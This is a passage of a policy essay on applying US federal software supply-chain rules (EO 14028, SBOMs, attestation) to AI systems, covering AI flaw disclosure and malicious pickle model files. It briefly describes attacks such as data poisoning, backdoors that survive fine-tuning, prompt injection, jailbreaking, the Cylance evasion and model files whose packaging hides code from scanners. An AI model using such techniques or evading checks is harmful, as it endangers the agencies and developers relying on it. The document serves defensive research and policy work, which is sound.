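# Extending US Federal Software Supply-Chain Security to AI and Machine Learning

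## How the federal government checks the security of its software suppliers

Federal agencies depend heavily on software from private companies. Since May 2021 the government has tried to use its buying power to make those companies show how they build their products, what the products contain and how they handle flaws found after the sale. Officials designed these requirements for ordinary software, such as email servers and network tools. Agencies now also buy products built around machine-learning models, and in November 2021 two policy researchers, James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto, proposed that the government's efforts expressly cover flaws in AI. How far that can work depends partly on the requirements themselves, which have changed a good deal, most sharply in January 2026, when the White House made many of them optional.

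### Supply chains and the SolarWinds intrusion

A software supply chain is everything and everyone that contributes to a software product before it reaches its user, including code, tools, services and suppliers. The product's separately identifiable parts are its components, and hardly any developer writes all of them. A commercial program typically contains libraries, which are ready-made code that other people maintain, and a build system turns its source code into the finished file. Anyone who can alter a library or the build system can alter the product without access to the customer's systems.

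Libraries are attractive targets because they usually receive all the privileges of the product that includes them. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) reports this point from a meeting of 14 practitioners from 10 government agencies. The meeting's example was XZ Utils, a file-compression library used in Linux systems worldwide. An attacker gradually became a maintainer of the library, then planted code that gave outsiders access to the machines running it. The code was discovered by accident in March 2024, before the compromised versions had spread widely.

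The intrusion that moved the government to act went through a software vendor. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a product that agencies and firms used to monitor and manage their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the attack. Intruders whom the US government later identified as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service entered SolarWinds's network as early as January 2019. They first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 they put malicious code into a file that SolarWinds unknowingly shipped in several updates available between late March and early June. On a customer's machine, the file lay dormant for about two weeks to avoid detection, then collected information about the system and contacted servers the intruders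 controlled. The intruders then decided whether the customer was worth pursuing. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence only in November 2020.

SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers and told the Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed a tainted version, as Paganini (2020) reported in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. The company later estimated, according to GAO, that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100 customers. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. Breaking into one supplier thus gave the intruders thousands of possible targets, from which they picked a small number for espionage. Customers were exposed by installing the vendor's own updates, so diligence did not protect them.

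Vijay D'Souza, a GAO director, told Congress in *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021) that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted the basic practices for managing supply-chain risk. Six had a process for reviewing suppliers before buying from them, three had procedures for detecting counterfeit or compromised products before using them, and none had a process for assessing supply-chain risk across the whole agency.

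### Section 4 of Executive Order 14028

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, partly in response to SolarWinds. The White House also gave the broader reason that companies ship too much software with serious flaws that adversaries exploit, and said that "for too long we have kicked the can down the road" (quoted in MeriTalk, *NIST Publishes New Definition of Critical Software for Cyber EO*).

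Section 4 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), deals with the software supply chain. The work starts with the bodies that write standards and ends with the bodies that control purchasing. The main steps were these:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Define "critical software" | 45 days |
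| Commerce Department, with its telecommunications agency, NTIA | Publish the minimum contents of a software bill of materials | 60 days |
| NIST | Publish security measures for agencies that run critical software, and minimum standards for vendors' testing of source code | 60 days |
| NIST | Publish preliminary supply-chain guidelines | 180 days |
| NIST | Issue guidance on secure development practices | 90 days after the preliminary guidelines |
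| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Require agencies to comply with that guidance for newly procured software | 30 days after the guidance |
| Department of Homeland Security | Recommend contract language that binds suppliers | 1 year |
| Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council) | Review the language and, "as appropriate", amend the government's purchasing rules | None |

Biden also specified much of what NIST's guidance had to contain. Suppliers were to build software in an environment separate from their other systems and use multi-factor authentication. They were to check for known and potential vulnerabilities before each release, keep provenance data (a record of where code and components came from), and run a program for outsiders to report flaws. Purchasers could ask for "artifacts", records showing that the supplier had done these things. Several of these requirements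 appear to be direct responses to SolarWinds, most obviously the separate build environment.

The term "critical software" has caused some confusion about which suppliers the order covers. NIST defines it as any software that has at least one of a list of attributes, or that directly depends on a component with one of them. The attributes include running with elevated privileges and having direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources. In October 2021, NIST added a note to its page *Critical Software Definition* (2021) saying that the definition matters only for how agencies manage software they already have, and that the order's purchasing requirements apply to all software. A product built on a machine-learning model would therefore not need to count as critical for the purchasing requirements to apply.

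The order directly bound only federal agencies, but through them it was meant to bind any company that wanted to sell them software. OMB would first tell agencies to apply NIST's guidance to new purchases, and to older software when they renewed a contract. An agency could ask for more time or for a waiver, but OMB could grant waivers only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited period and with a plan for managing the risk. The FAR Council would then write the requirements into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. After that, agencies were to remove non-complying products from the standing contracts and schedules through which they place many of their orders, which would be a serious commercial penalty for a software company.

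This last step, which had the most force behind it but no deadline, never took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT) reports in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* that the FAR amendment has been a pending case since 2023, and the firm is unsure whether the case will go forward.

### The instruments and the bodies that run them

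Six instruments make up the federal approach. Some predate the order.

- Development standards describe how a careful developer works, and the main one is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF).
- An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it follows specified security practices.
- A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components and how they relate, which lets a buyer find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product.
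- Vulnerability handling covers the routines by which suppliers and agencies receive reports of flaws, tell the people affected and fix the problem.
- Contract terms turn any of these practices into an obligation that the supplier owes the agency.
- Supplier exclusion bars agencies from buying from particular companies, however carefully those companies build their products.

The government excludes some suppliers under separate laws. A defense law for fiscal year 2019 prohibits agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with firms that use it. A second law, enacted in December 2018, created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a cross-agency body that directs agencies on how to reduce supply-chain risk.

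NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes the standards but does not enforce them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, wrote a common attestation form, runs the repository for completed forms, and issues emergency directives during attacks. OMB, part of the Executive Office of the President, oversees agencies' information security policies, except for national security systems. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP, the program that authorises cloud services for federal use. The heads of GSA, the Defense Department and NASA jointly amend the FAR, and the Defense Department has its own supplement to it for its contractors.

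OMB pushed attestation harder than any other instrument, but the officials whom Miller and colleagues convened in August 2024 thought it was a sound idea that had been poorly carried out. The SSDF offers guidelines rather than a discrete checklist that a supplier can satisfy. Some agencies collected the forms but would not do the extra work of uploading them to the central repository, and some vendors asked for more money to comply. Nobody was sure which agency had the resources to enforce the policy. Biden accepted part of this criticism in a second executive order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), which acknowledges that some providers commit to good practices but still leave well-known, exploitable flaws in their products.

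The requirement for SBOMs was weaker still. The 2021 order listed them among the practices that NIST's guidance should cover. As DWT reads OMB's later memo, agencies could ask for an SBOM if the software was critical enough or they otherwise saw a need. Miller and colleagues overstate the order when they describe it as obliging everyone who sells software to the government to supply one.

### The parts of an AI system

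Conventional software is mostly instructions that people or tools wrote and a reviewer can, in principle, read. An AI system also contains such code, but its behaviour comes largely from training. It has five parts that matter here, and each may come from a different supplier.

Training data is the text, images or other material from which the model learns. Training code shows the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts it to reduce them. This process produces the model weights, often billions of numbers, which determine what the model does. A developer can store and copy the weights like any other file, but nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do in a given case. Runtime software loads the weights, feeds in a user's request and returns the output. Connected tools are the search engines, databases, email accounts or other programs that the model can use, and they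 determine how much damage a bad output can do.

An agency might hire a contractor to build a system that sorts benefit claims. The contractor may start with a base model, which another company has already trained, and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use) on past claims. It may then run the fine-tuned model on freely available runtime software and connect it to the agency's case database. An SBOM that covers only code would list the runtime software and the database connector. It could omit the base model, its training data and the past claims, all of which shape the system's decisions.

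How an agency obtains a model also affects what it can check. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agency can run the model on its own machines, examine the file, test the model for as long as it likes and keep an unchanged copy. But the agency must then secure and update the system itself, and the government may have no contract with the original developer that would let it demand an attestation. The agency may also be unable to examine the training data, which developers of open-weight models often do not release.

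A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the customer uses it over a network without receiving the weights. The agency usually has a supplier with whom it can negotiate terms, but it has no model file to inspect. Unless the contract says otherwise, the provider may also replace the model without changing the service's name. A hosted model therefore resembles a cloud service, which FedRAMP covers, while an open-weight model is more like an open-source library such as XZ Utils. Some models fit both descriptions, since a cloud company may host an open-weight model that someone else trained.

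### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

- 12 May 2021: Biden signs Executive Order 14028.
- November 2021: Dempsey and Grotto publish their proposal on AI flaws.
- 2022 and 2023: OMB issues memos M-22-18 and M-23-16, which direct agencies to obtain attestations from their software vendors. The FAR case opens in 2023.
- 16 January 2025: Biden signs Executive Order 14144, which builds on the 2021 order. Suppliers are to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence, CISA is to check a sample, and the National Cyber Director is to publish the results.
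- 6 June 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). It amends the January order by striking out the checking of attestations, but keeps an update of the SSDF and a provision on AI vulnerabilities, both with new deadlines. The 2021 order stays in force. The Congressional Research Service, in *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), describes a shift away from consolidating cybersecurity duties at the federal level.
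- 23 January 2026: OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinds both OMB memos in M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). Agencies must still keep complete inventories and set their own assurance policies, but attestation forms and SBOMs become optional.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that creates a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).
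- July 2026: CISA replaces NTIA's 2021 list of what an SBOM should contain, as Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*. It also gives agencies recommendations on patching open-source software, assessing its risks and taking part in open-source projects, which Jamison (2026) covers in *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*.

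## The 2021 proposal to count AI flaws as software supply-chain flaws

By the autumn of 2021, agencies had published several of the documents that Executive Order 14028 called for, but these hardly mentioned AI. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center called this a mistake. They thought that the new rules already covered AI, but that too few people realised it, so the government should say so expressly. NIST had supported their research, and they addressed about half of their recommendations to it.

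### Why AI weaknesses would already count

Most of the working paper concerns vulnerability disclosure and management. In disclosure, outside researchers report security flaws to the company or agency responsible. In management, the recipient either removes the flaw (remediation) or makes it harder to exploit or less harmful (mitigation). Dempsey and Grotto argued that both processes should cover weaknesses specific to machine learning. They started from the usual definition of information security as the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

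Attackers can breach confidentiality by querying a model until they can reconstruct some of its training data, or by working out whether a particular person's record was in that data. They can breach integrity by tampering with the training data (data poisoning), or by making small changes to an input so that the model misreads it (evasion). If operators stop trusting a model's outputs, they may have to switch it off, making it unavailable. The main attacks on models therefore cause kinds of harm that security rules already address, even where the method has no close parallel in ordinary hacking.

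Existing definitions also support the proposal. CISA's 2020 directive on disclosure, for example, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and a machine-learning system is plainly an information system. This interpretation relies on broad wording, though, and CISA had not confirmed it. The argument is also limited to weaknesses that an adversary could exploit on purpose. Dempsey and Grotto left unintended failures as a separate question.

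### The recommendations

Part IV of the paper goes through the federal initiatives then under way and proposes a change to each.

1. NIST should specifically mention AI and machine-learning vulnerabilities in its supply-chain guidance. Through the planned contract terms, a mention there could eventually have become an obligation for suppliers. A week later Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, asked for a reference to AI in the contract language as well.
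2. NTIA and other agencies should develop SBOMs with AI in mind, and an SBOM for an AI product should list any base models that went into it.
3. Homeland Security should make clear that CISA's directive, which requires agencies to publish policies for receiving reports of flaws, includes flaws in AI systems. It should also start working out what is different about disclosing them.
4. OMB should carry out Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in government.
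5. The government should perhaps fund research, or convene a working group, on AI flaws that have no CVE identifier. This is the public serial number that lets everyone refer to the same disclosed vulnerability.
6. NIST should state that its guidelines on vulnerability disclosure, which Congress had required in a 2020 law on connected devices, include AI.
7. NIST should write its planned AI Risk Management Framework as an extension of its existing work on digital risk. It should also widen its draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning to include the ordinary attacks that a deployed system would face.

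Training data was hard to fit into the SBOM recommendation. NTIA had described a product as a tree of components, each of which may have components of its own. A base model fits this description fairly well because a developer takes it from outside and its weaknesses may carry over into the finished product. Training data fits less well because it shapes the model but usually isn't part of what the customer receives. Dempsey and Grotto thought buyers would need to know about the data, but their formal recommendation includes base models but not training data, and they mention the data's origin only among their ideas for future work. They also saw a risk that naming the dataset behind a model could make it easier for attackers to find something to poison.

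Unlike Biden's order, Trump's Executive Order 13960 explicitly addressed AI. It told agencies to review the AI they were already using against a set of principles, including resilience against adversarial manipulation, and to plan either to make each application comply or to retire it. By November 2021, Biden had not rescinded the order, but OMB had not published the roadmap for its policy guidance, which was due by 1 June. Dempsey and Grotto read the order as requiring agencies to address the security weaknesses of their AI or stop using it. Few of those weaknesses had a known fix in 2021, so enforcing the order strictly would probably have made agencies retire a good deal of their AI.

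The recommendation about CVE identifiers concerns how the security industry decides which vulnerabilities count as known. Suppliers who promise to patch all known vulnerabilities often mean only those in the National Vulnerability Database, the federal catalogue built on CVE identifiers, and automated tools are likely to check only for those too. Engineers can therefore easily overlook a weakness that has no identifier, even if researchers have published it. Jonathan Spring and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had already looked at assigning identifiers to AI flaws in 2020. They found it more feasible for a particular model, which usually has an owner, than for a weakness in a widely used training method, which has none. Dempsey and Grotto were unsure whether the CVE system could adapt, but they did not want agencies to wait until that was settled.

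Nothing in the list needed a new statute or agency. Most of the items call for an agency to declare that its existing work includes AI, and only the SBOM and CVE items require much technical work. This made the proposal easy to adopt, but a declaration that a rule covers AI does not explain how suppliers can comply with it.

### Already covered, but in need of a mention

Dempsey called the position a "dilemma". Naming AI is redundant if it is just another kind of software, and may encourage the belief that it is special. But if agencies do not name it, people may go on assuming that it is exempt. In a footnote, the working paper opposes making AI a policy area of its own but considers it "better for now" to name it, because policymakers tend to treat it separately and so few people know about its weaknesses. The paper cites a Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the tools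 to secure their machine-learning systems.

A rule's wording can cover AI even if its readers don't believe it does and so don't apply it to AI. But naming AI in some rules could still do harm. Lawyers often infer from an express mention in one document that an omission in another is deliberate, so a contractor could argue that any rule without the word "AI" does not apply to its model. Dempsey and Grotto anticipated this argument and stressed in their conclusion that neither a policy's failure to mention AI nor another policy's mention of it should be read as excluding AI. But a working paper cannot bind a contracting officer, so the government would have to include this principle in a federal document, preferably as one general statement from the White House or OMB.

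"For now" is also rather vague. The 2021 proposal predicted that policymakers would eventually see models as another type of software, but it gave no test for when they had done so. Four years later, that point still seemed distant. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no vulnerability disclosure policy, while only 18% mentioned AI risks. A vendor that does not mention AI may regard it as covered, but a researcher with a flaw to report cannot tell. The 2021 proposal was meant to remove this uncertainty.

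The tension is more serious when it comes to what a supplier would have to do. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a researcher delays publication so that the developer can fix the flaw. Dempsey and Grotto conceded that many machine-learning weaknesses have no known fix, so the delay may achieve nothing, and the best response may be to limit the damage or not to deploy the model. They suggested that if many models share such a weakness, users should assume that theirs has it without waiting for a report. Ordinary vulnerability management relies mainly on reports about particular products, so this would change the practice as well as extend it to AI. Dempsey and Grotto wanted NIST to presume that AI risks are extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise", but their paper contains some of the evidence that could rebut that presumption.

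### Lohn's three shared resources

Five months earlier, in *Poison in the Well* (2021), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had identified three resources shared by AI developers that the government should help protect: machine-learning libraries, base models and datasets. A product can depend heavily on these resources. In 2016, Google Translate's engineers cut its code from 500,000 lines to 500 by moving to neural networks, but those 500 lines called on datasets, models and libraries, including TensorFlow, which has 2.5 million lines. In early 2021, developers were downloading TensorFlow about four million times a month from a single distribution site.

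Of the three resources, libraries are the easiest to check because they consist of ordinary code that a reviewer can read, although a library may have thousands of contributors. Datasets are harder, since an attacker may need to alter only a small portion of one to affect every model that trains on it. Base models are harder still, because the publisher may withhold the training data or publish a clean dataset when the model learned from a poisoned one. Lohn described a hypothetical language model built with software from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and datasets. Almost a thousand people had contributed to that software, and it depended on libraries from Google and Facebook. He thought it virtually impossible for a developer to find out who had shaped all the parts.

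Lohn also gave the government a more active role than Dempsey and Grotto did. They mostly wanted agencies to extend the demands they already made of suppliers and of themselves, while Lohn wanted officials to identify the most critical shared resources, evaluate them for security and offer them from a trusted source. He also proposed grants for basic maintenance and competitions to find better ways of detecting tampering. In *Securing the Digital Commons*, his May 2022 testimony to two House subcommittees, Lohn (2022) suggested that NIST or the National AI Research Resource, a federal effort to give researchers access to AI tools, could provide trusted versions. He added that SBOMs would help agencies keep a prioritised list of their AI systems and the resources behind them.

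The contract-based approach usually cannot reach datasets and model weights that their makers release for free. These proposals would partly fill that gap by providing a trusted federal source for such components. Lohn told the subcommittees that there was no good way to find out whether a downloaded model has a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off), and that backdoors can survive when a developer adapts the model to a new task. A repository could therefore assure users that they had the same file the evaluators had examined, but not that the evaluators had found every flaw in it.

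### The 2022 workshop and its four differences

Dempsey, Lohn and Spring were among the organisers of a workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022 to examine how far AI vulnerabilities resemble ordinary ones. Those attending included security staff from industry, academics who study attacks on models, lawyers and government officials. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, published the results the following April. They set out four differences:

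- AI vulnerabilities generally arise from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers often cannot predict them before training the model, and cannot test every input a user might give it afterwards.
- A patch may require retraining, possibly at considerable expense, or may not be feasible at all. Retraining for security can also make the model worse at its normal work.
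- Vulnerabilities may be short-lived or local. Some organisations update their models constantly with new data, and others run many separately fine-tuned versions of one model, so neither an attack nor a mitigation necessarily carries over from one version to the next.
- People often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system, but it is hard to say whether that is an attack or something the designers should have expected.

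The third difference is the most relevant to supply chains. If a hundred products contain fine-tuned versions of the same base model, a list of components will show which products might have inherited a newly discovered weakness, but someone would still have to test each one to find out whether it did.

Participants nevertheless thought the existing processes for numbering, scoring and disclosing vulnerabilities were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. They accepted that the differences would complicate the work and shift effort from remediation towards mitigation, but did not think they justified separate processes. Musser and colleagues therefore urged researchers and companies to experiment with extending the existing processes to AI. They warned organisations against giving the job to their current security teams without extra training and resources.

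The participants took much the same view of the law. They wanted agencies to explain how AI security fits within their existing authority, as the Federal Trade Commission had done for companies using AI under two credit laws. They saw no need yet to amend the anti-hacking statute, even though it is unclear whether it covers attacks that require no unauthorised access. Musser and colleagues acknowledged, however, that the law they proposed to extend is incomplete. The United States has no comprehensive cybersecurity statute, and courts have rarely ruled on who is liable for security failings, so extending the existing rules to AI would extend these gaps too.

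The workshop's conclusion reflects the judgement of well-placed practitioners, but nobody had tried the existing processes on a large number of AI flaws, and most of the known attacks came from research settings. Dempsey had also argued for the same conclusion before he helped organise the event, so the workshop is not an independent check on the 2021 proposal. The participants met four months before the release of ChatGPT, and their discussion drew largely on image recognition and similar systems. Chatbots have since made it much harder to decide what counts as a vulnerability.

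### Flaws outside the security definition

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues for a separate disclosure process for AI because the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability is too narrow. The program defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many of the AI failures people complain about, such as racial bias, involve no attacker and harm none of the three. The paper therefore proposes a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design.

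They also argued that proving a flaw in a model takes different evidence. One demonstration is usually enough to prove a conventional vulnerability. But people expect a spam filter to misjudge some messages, so a single missed email proves very little. A simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Claims of bias are harder still to verify, because the person reporting may have picked an unrepresentative sample, and the vendor may be the only party with enough data to check. Some errors, though, are unacceptable even once. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Google's image classifier labelling a Black person as a gorilla.

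The proposed remedy, coordinated flaw disclosure, begins with a model card, a document in which the vendor describes a model and its intended uses. The vendor would add measurable statements of what the whole system should do and a list of known problems it does not plan to fix soon. Someone who finds a flaw would submit sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have given. The vendor would check whether the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour violates the stated intent and falls within scope. If the vendor rejected the report, the submitter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data the submitter cannot see. Software would periodically retest accepted flaws, because a later version of a model can bring back a problem that an earlier version had solved.

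The panel is the most valuable part of the scheme, since an ordinary security team has no procedure for deciding whether a sample is representative. The scheme's main weakness is its reliance on model cards. A vendor that promises little in its card will have few reportable flaws, and Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that cards vary widely and that many models have no public card. They found the card for one base model from the French company Mistral too sparse for the process to work. A federal agency could partly solve this by writing the intended behaviour into its contract, but that would protect only the agencies that did so.

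The two sides disagree about less than it first appears. Cattell and colleagues would leave conventional bugs in AI software to the CVE system, and Dempsey and Grotto had set unintended failures aside. If a benefits agency's model is less accurate for applicants from one region, both sides could agree that this is not a security vulnerability, and a supply-chain rule limited to security would not cover it. The agency might well care more about this flaw than about many vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to have some process for it.

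The disagreement is mainly about deliberate attacks that exploit what a model has learned. In 2019 researchers found that they could get malicious files past Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning, by adding strings of text from a popular video game. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, published a notice, but the flaw received no CVE identifier. Dempsey and Grotto considered this the kind of attack that security policy should cover. Cattell and colleagues cite it as a sign that the existing system has no settled way to handle such cases. Whether such attacks count also depends on how a vulnerability is defined. Musser and colleagues used CERT's definition, which includes anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. That definition would cover more model behaviour than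 the CVE program's.

### One process or two

CISA staff firmly supported a single set of rules for AI and other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, an August 2023 blog post, Lai and Spring wrote that AI is a type of software system, that its flaws need CVE identifiers, and that SBOMs should include models and their data. They conceded that some AI-specific problems would remain after developers adopted ordinary good practice, but considered them important mainly where the rest of the system is secure, since an attacker who wants to change a model's output can often just break into the machine that runs it. This is a sound argument about priorities, but it does not help much with a hosted chatbot whose provider has secured the machine and whose users can still prompt it to misbehave.

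Vendors' policies lend some support to each side. Piao and colleagues found that vendors whose policies discuss AI accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text overrides a model's instructions, 71% of the time. They accepted reports of jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules, 27% of the time, and reports of hallucination, in which a model confidently makes things up, 17% of the time. Vendors can evidently fit many attacks on models into a security process. But most of the publicly recorded AI incidents in the study involved unsafe content, which vendors' security programs tend to exclude, so people who find such problems often have no obvious place to report them.

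Trump chose the single process for the government's own vulnerability management. *Executive Order 14306* (2025) gave the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to bring AI software vulnerabilities into their agencies' existing procedures for tracking, response and reporting. In July 2025, a month after the order, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, which was closer to a separate institution. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first such centre not tied to a particular industry. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information-technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argued for using the existing centres. A CISA official later said that the administration was committed to information sharing but wanted to "get that relationship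 right", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Some researchers still want dedicated bodies for AI flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for AI disclosure centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to all reports on its Llama 3.3 model. The centres' methods would come largely from cybersecurity.

A more recent reporting form accepts any kind of AI flaw and lets people send reports to existing security bodies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts before building the form. The paper's lead authors include Avijit Ghosh, who also worked on the 2024 proposal. The form asks early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the answers determine the later questions. The reporter can then send one machine-readable report to several recipients,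 including developers, CERT and CISA.

This arrangement seems better for a federal buyer than a single definition or two separate systems, because the person who finds a flaw doesn't have to decide first whether it is a security matter. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions of the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also does not yet support flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model, which are the most important ones to trace under a supply-chain policy.

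## Malicious code in model files, AI packages and agent tools

Some attacks on AI systems need no new definition of a vulnerability. An attacker gets harmful code into something that developers download, and the code runs on their machines, as it did on the machines of SolarWinds's customers. The new element is the carrier, which may be a file of model weights, a package for building AI products, or a tool that an AI agent uses. If existing security rules cover AI, as Dempsey and Grotto argued, that should be easiest to show for these attacks.

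### Why loading a model can run code

Opening a file of model weights can be dangerous, even though the weights are just numbers, because the file may be in the pickle format. Python, the main programming language of machine learning, provides pickle for saving objects from a program's memory. Pickle can save almost anything because it stores instructions for rebuilding an object instead of a plain description of it.

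*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in loading such a file. First, a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch finds the pickle instructions inside the model file, which is often a compressed archive. Python then carries out the instructions one by one. Most rebuild ordinary objects, but some import a function from elsewhere on the computer and call it. When the instructions end, the object they have built is the model. A harmless file calls functions that put the model's layers back together, but a malicious one can call a function that runs commands on the operating system before the user has asked the model to do anything.

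The risk falls on whoever loads the file. For a hosted model that is the provider, and for an open-weight model it is the agency or contractor that downloads it.

### Safer formats and how many developers use them

In 2022 Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a format designed to remove this risk. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a safetensors file has a header that describes the contents, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no instructions for Python to execute. However, the format does not check whether the numbers are safe, so a model with a backdoor in its weights can be stored in a safetensors file like any other model.

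Developers who still need pickle files can use PyTorch's restricted loader, which blocks any function outside an approved list, but many legitimate models need other functions. *PickleBall* (2025) examined 1,426 Hugging Face repositories with pickled models and found that 219 of them, or 15%, contained models that this loader rejects. The paper presents a more flexible loader, also called PickleBall, but Qin and colleagues note that it failed on 51 of the 252 harmless models in the paper's own evaluation. Users are likely to turn off the protection when a model will not load.

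A repository can also hold Python code that defines how the model works, and this code can be unsafe even when the weights are safe. Hugging Face's software runs the code only if the developer sets an option to trust it, but *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz) reports that developers often hard-code that option to on.

Estimates of safetensors adoption differ widely. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) puts it at 6.6% of models. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) counts over 700,000 models in the format, which would be about a quarter of the 2.7 million that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026. The two figures almost certainly describe different sets of models, and neither accounts for which models people use.

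Qin and colleagues' count is more useful to a buyer because it covers only recent and popular models. They examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained a total of 9,544 pickle files. Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file came from a repository with 7.2 million downloads a month, so an agency cannot avoid pickle just by choosing well-known publishers. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which monthly downloads of repositories with pickled models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

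### What model hubs scan for

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded pickle files and shows the results on its website. A scanner reads a file's instructions without executing them and compares the functions they import with lists of safe or dangerous ones. Like a mail server checking attachments, it can miss a malicious file or flag a safe one.

The hub had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, which are rebuilt with a common Python function that an attacker could also use. A third of the files were labelled "caution", too many for most users to look into.

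They then ran three widely used scanners on 715 files, of which 706 were harmless and nine were malicious examples that researchers had built.

| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | Share of scanned harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

All three scanners failed to scan seven of the malicious files, because the files' packaging hid the harmful instructions from scanners but not from the software that loads models. ModelScan scanned the remaining two and flagged neither. The hub had either labelled the harmless files unsafe or not scanned them, so the false-alarm rates for ordinary uploads may be lower. Even so, Fickling is nearly useless as a filter because it flags almost everything.

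Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tracks how a file uses each function it imports, then asks a language model whether that use looks like normal loading. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, though the researchers had constructed some of the malicious files themselves.

Malicious models seem to be rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) downloaded PyTorch and Keras models from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories, ran 77,974 of the models and flagged 23 as suspicious. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* reports that an earlier scanner, MalHug, found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. With so few real cases, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. At the rate of 23 in 77,974, a batch of 10,000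 files would contain about three suspicious ones. DITTO's error rate would add about 70 false alarms, which a security team could review, while PickleScan's would add about 2,500.

### Compromised AI packages

Attackers have done more visible damage through the ordinary code packages used with models. Developers install most of these from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and often let their tools fetch the newest version automatically.

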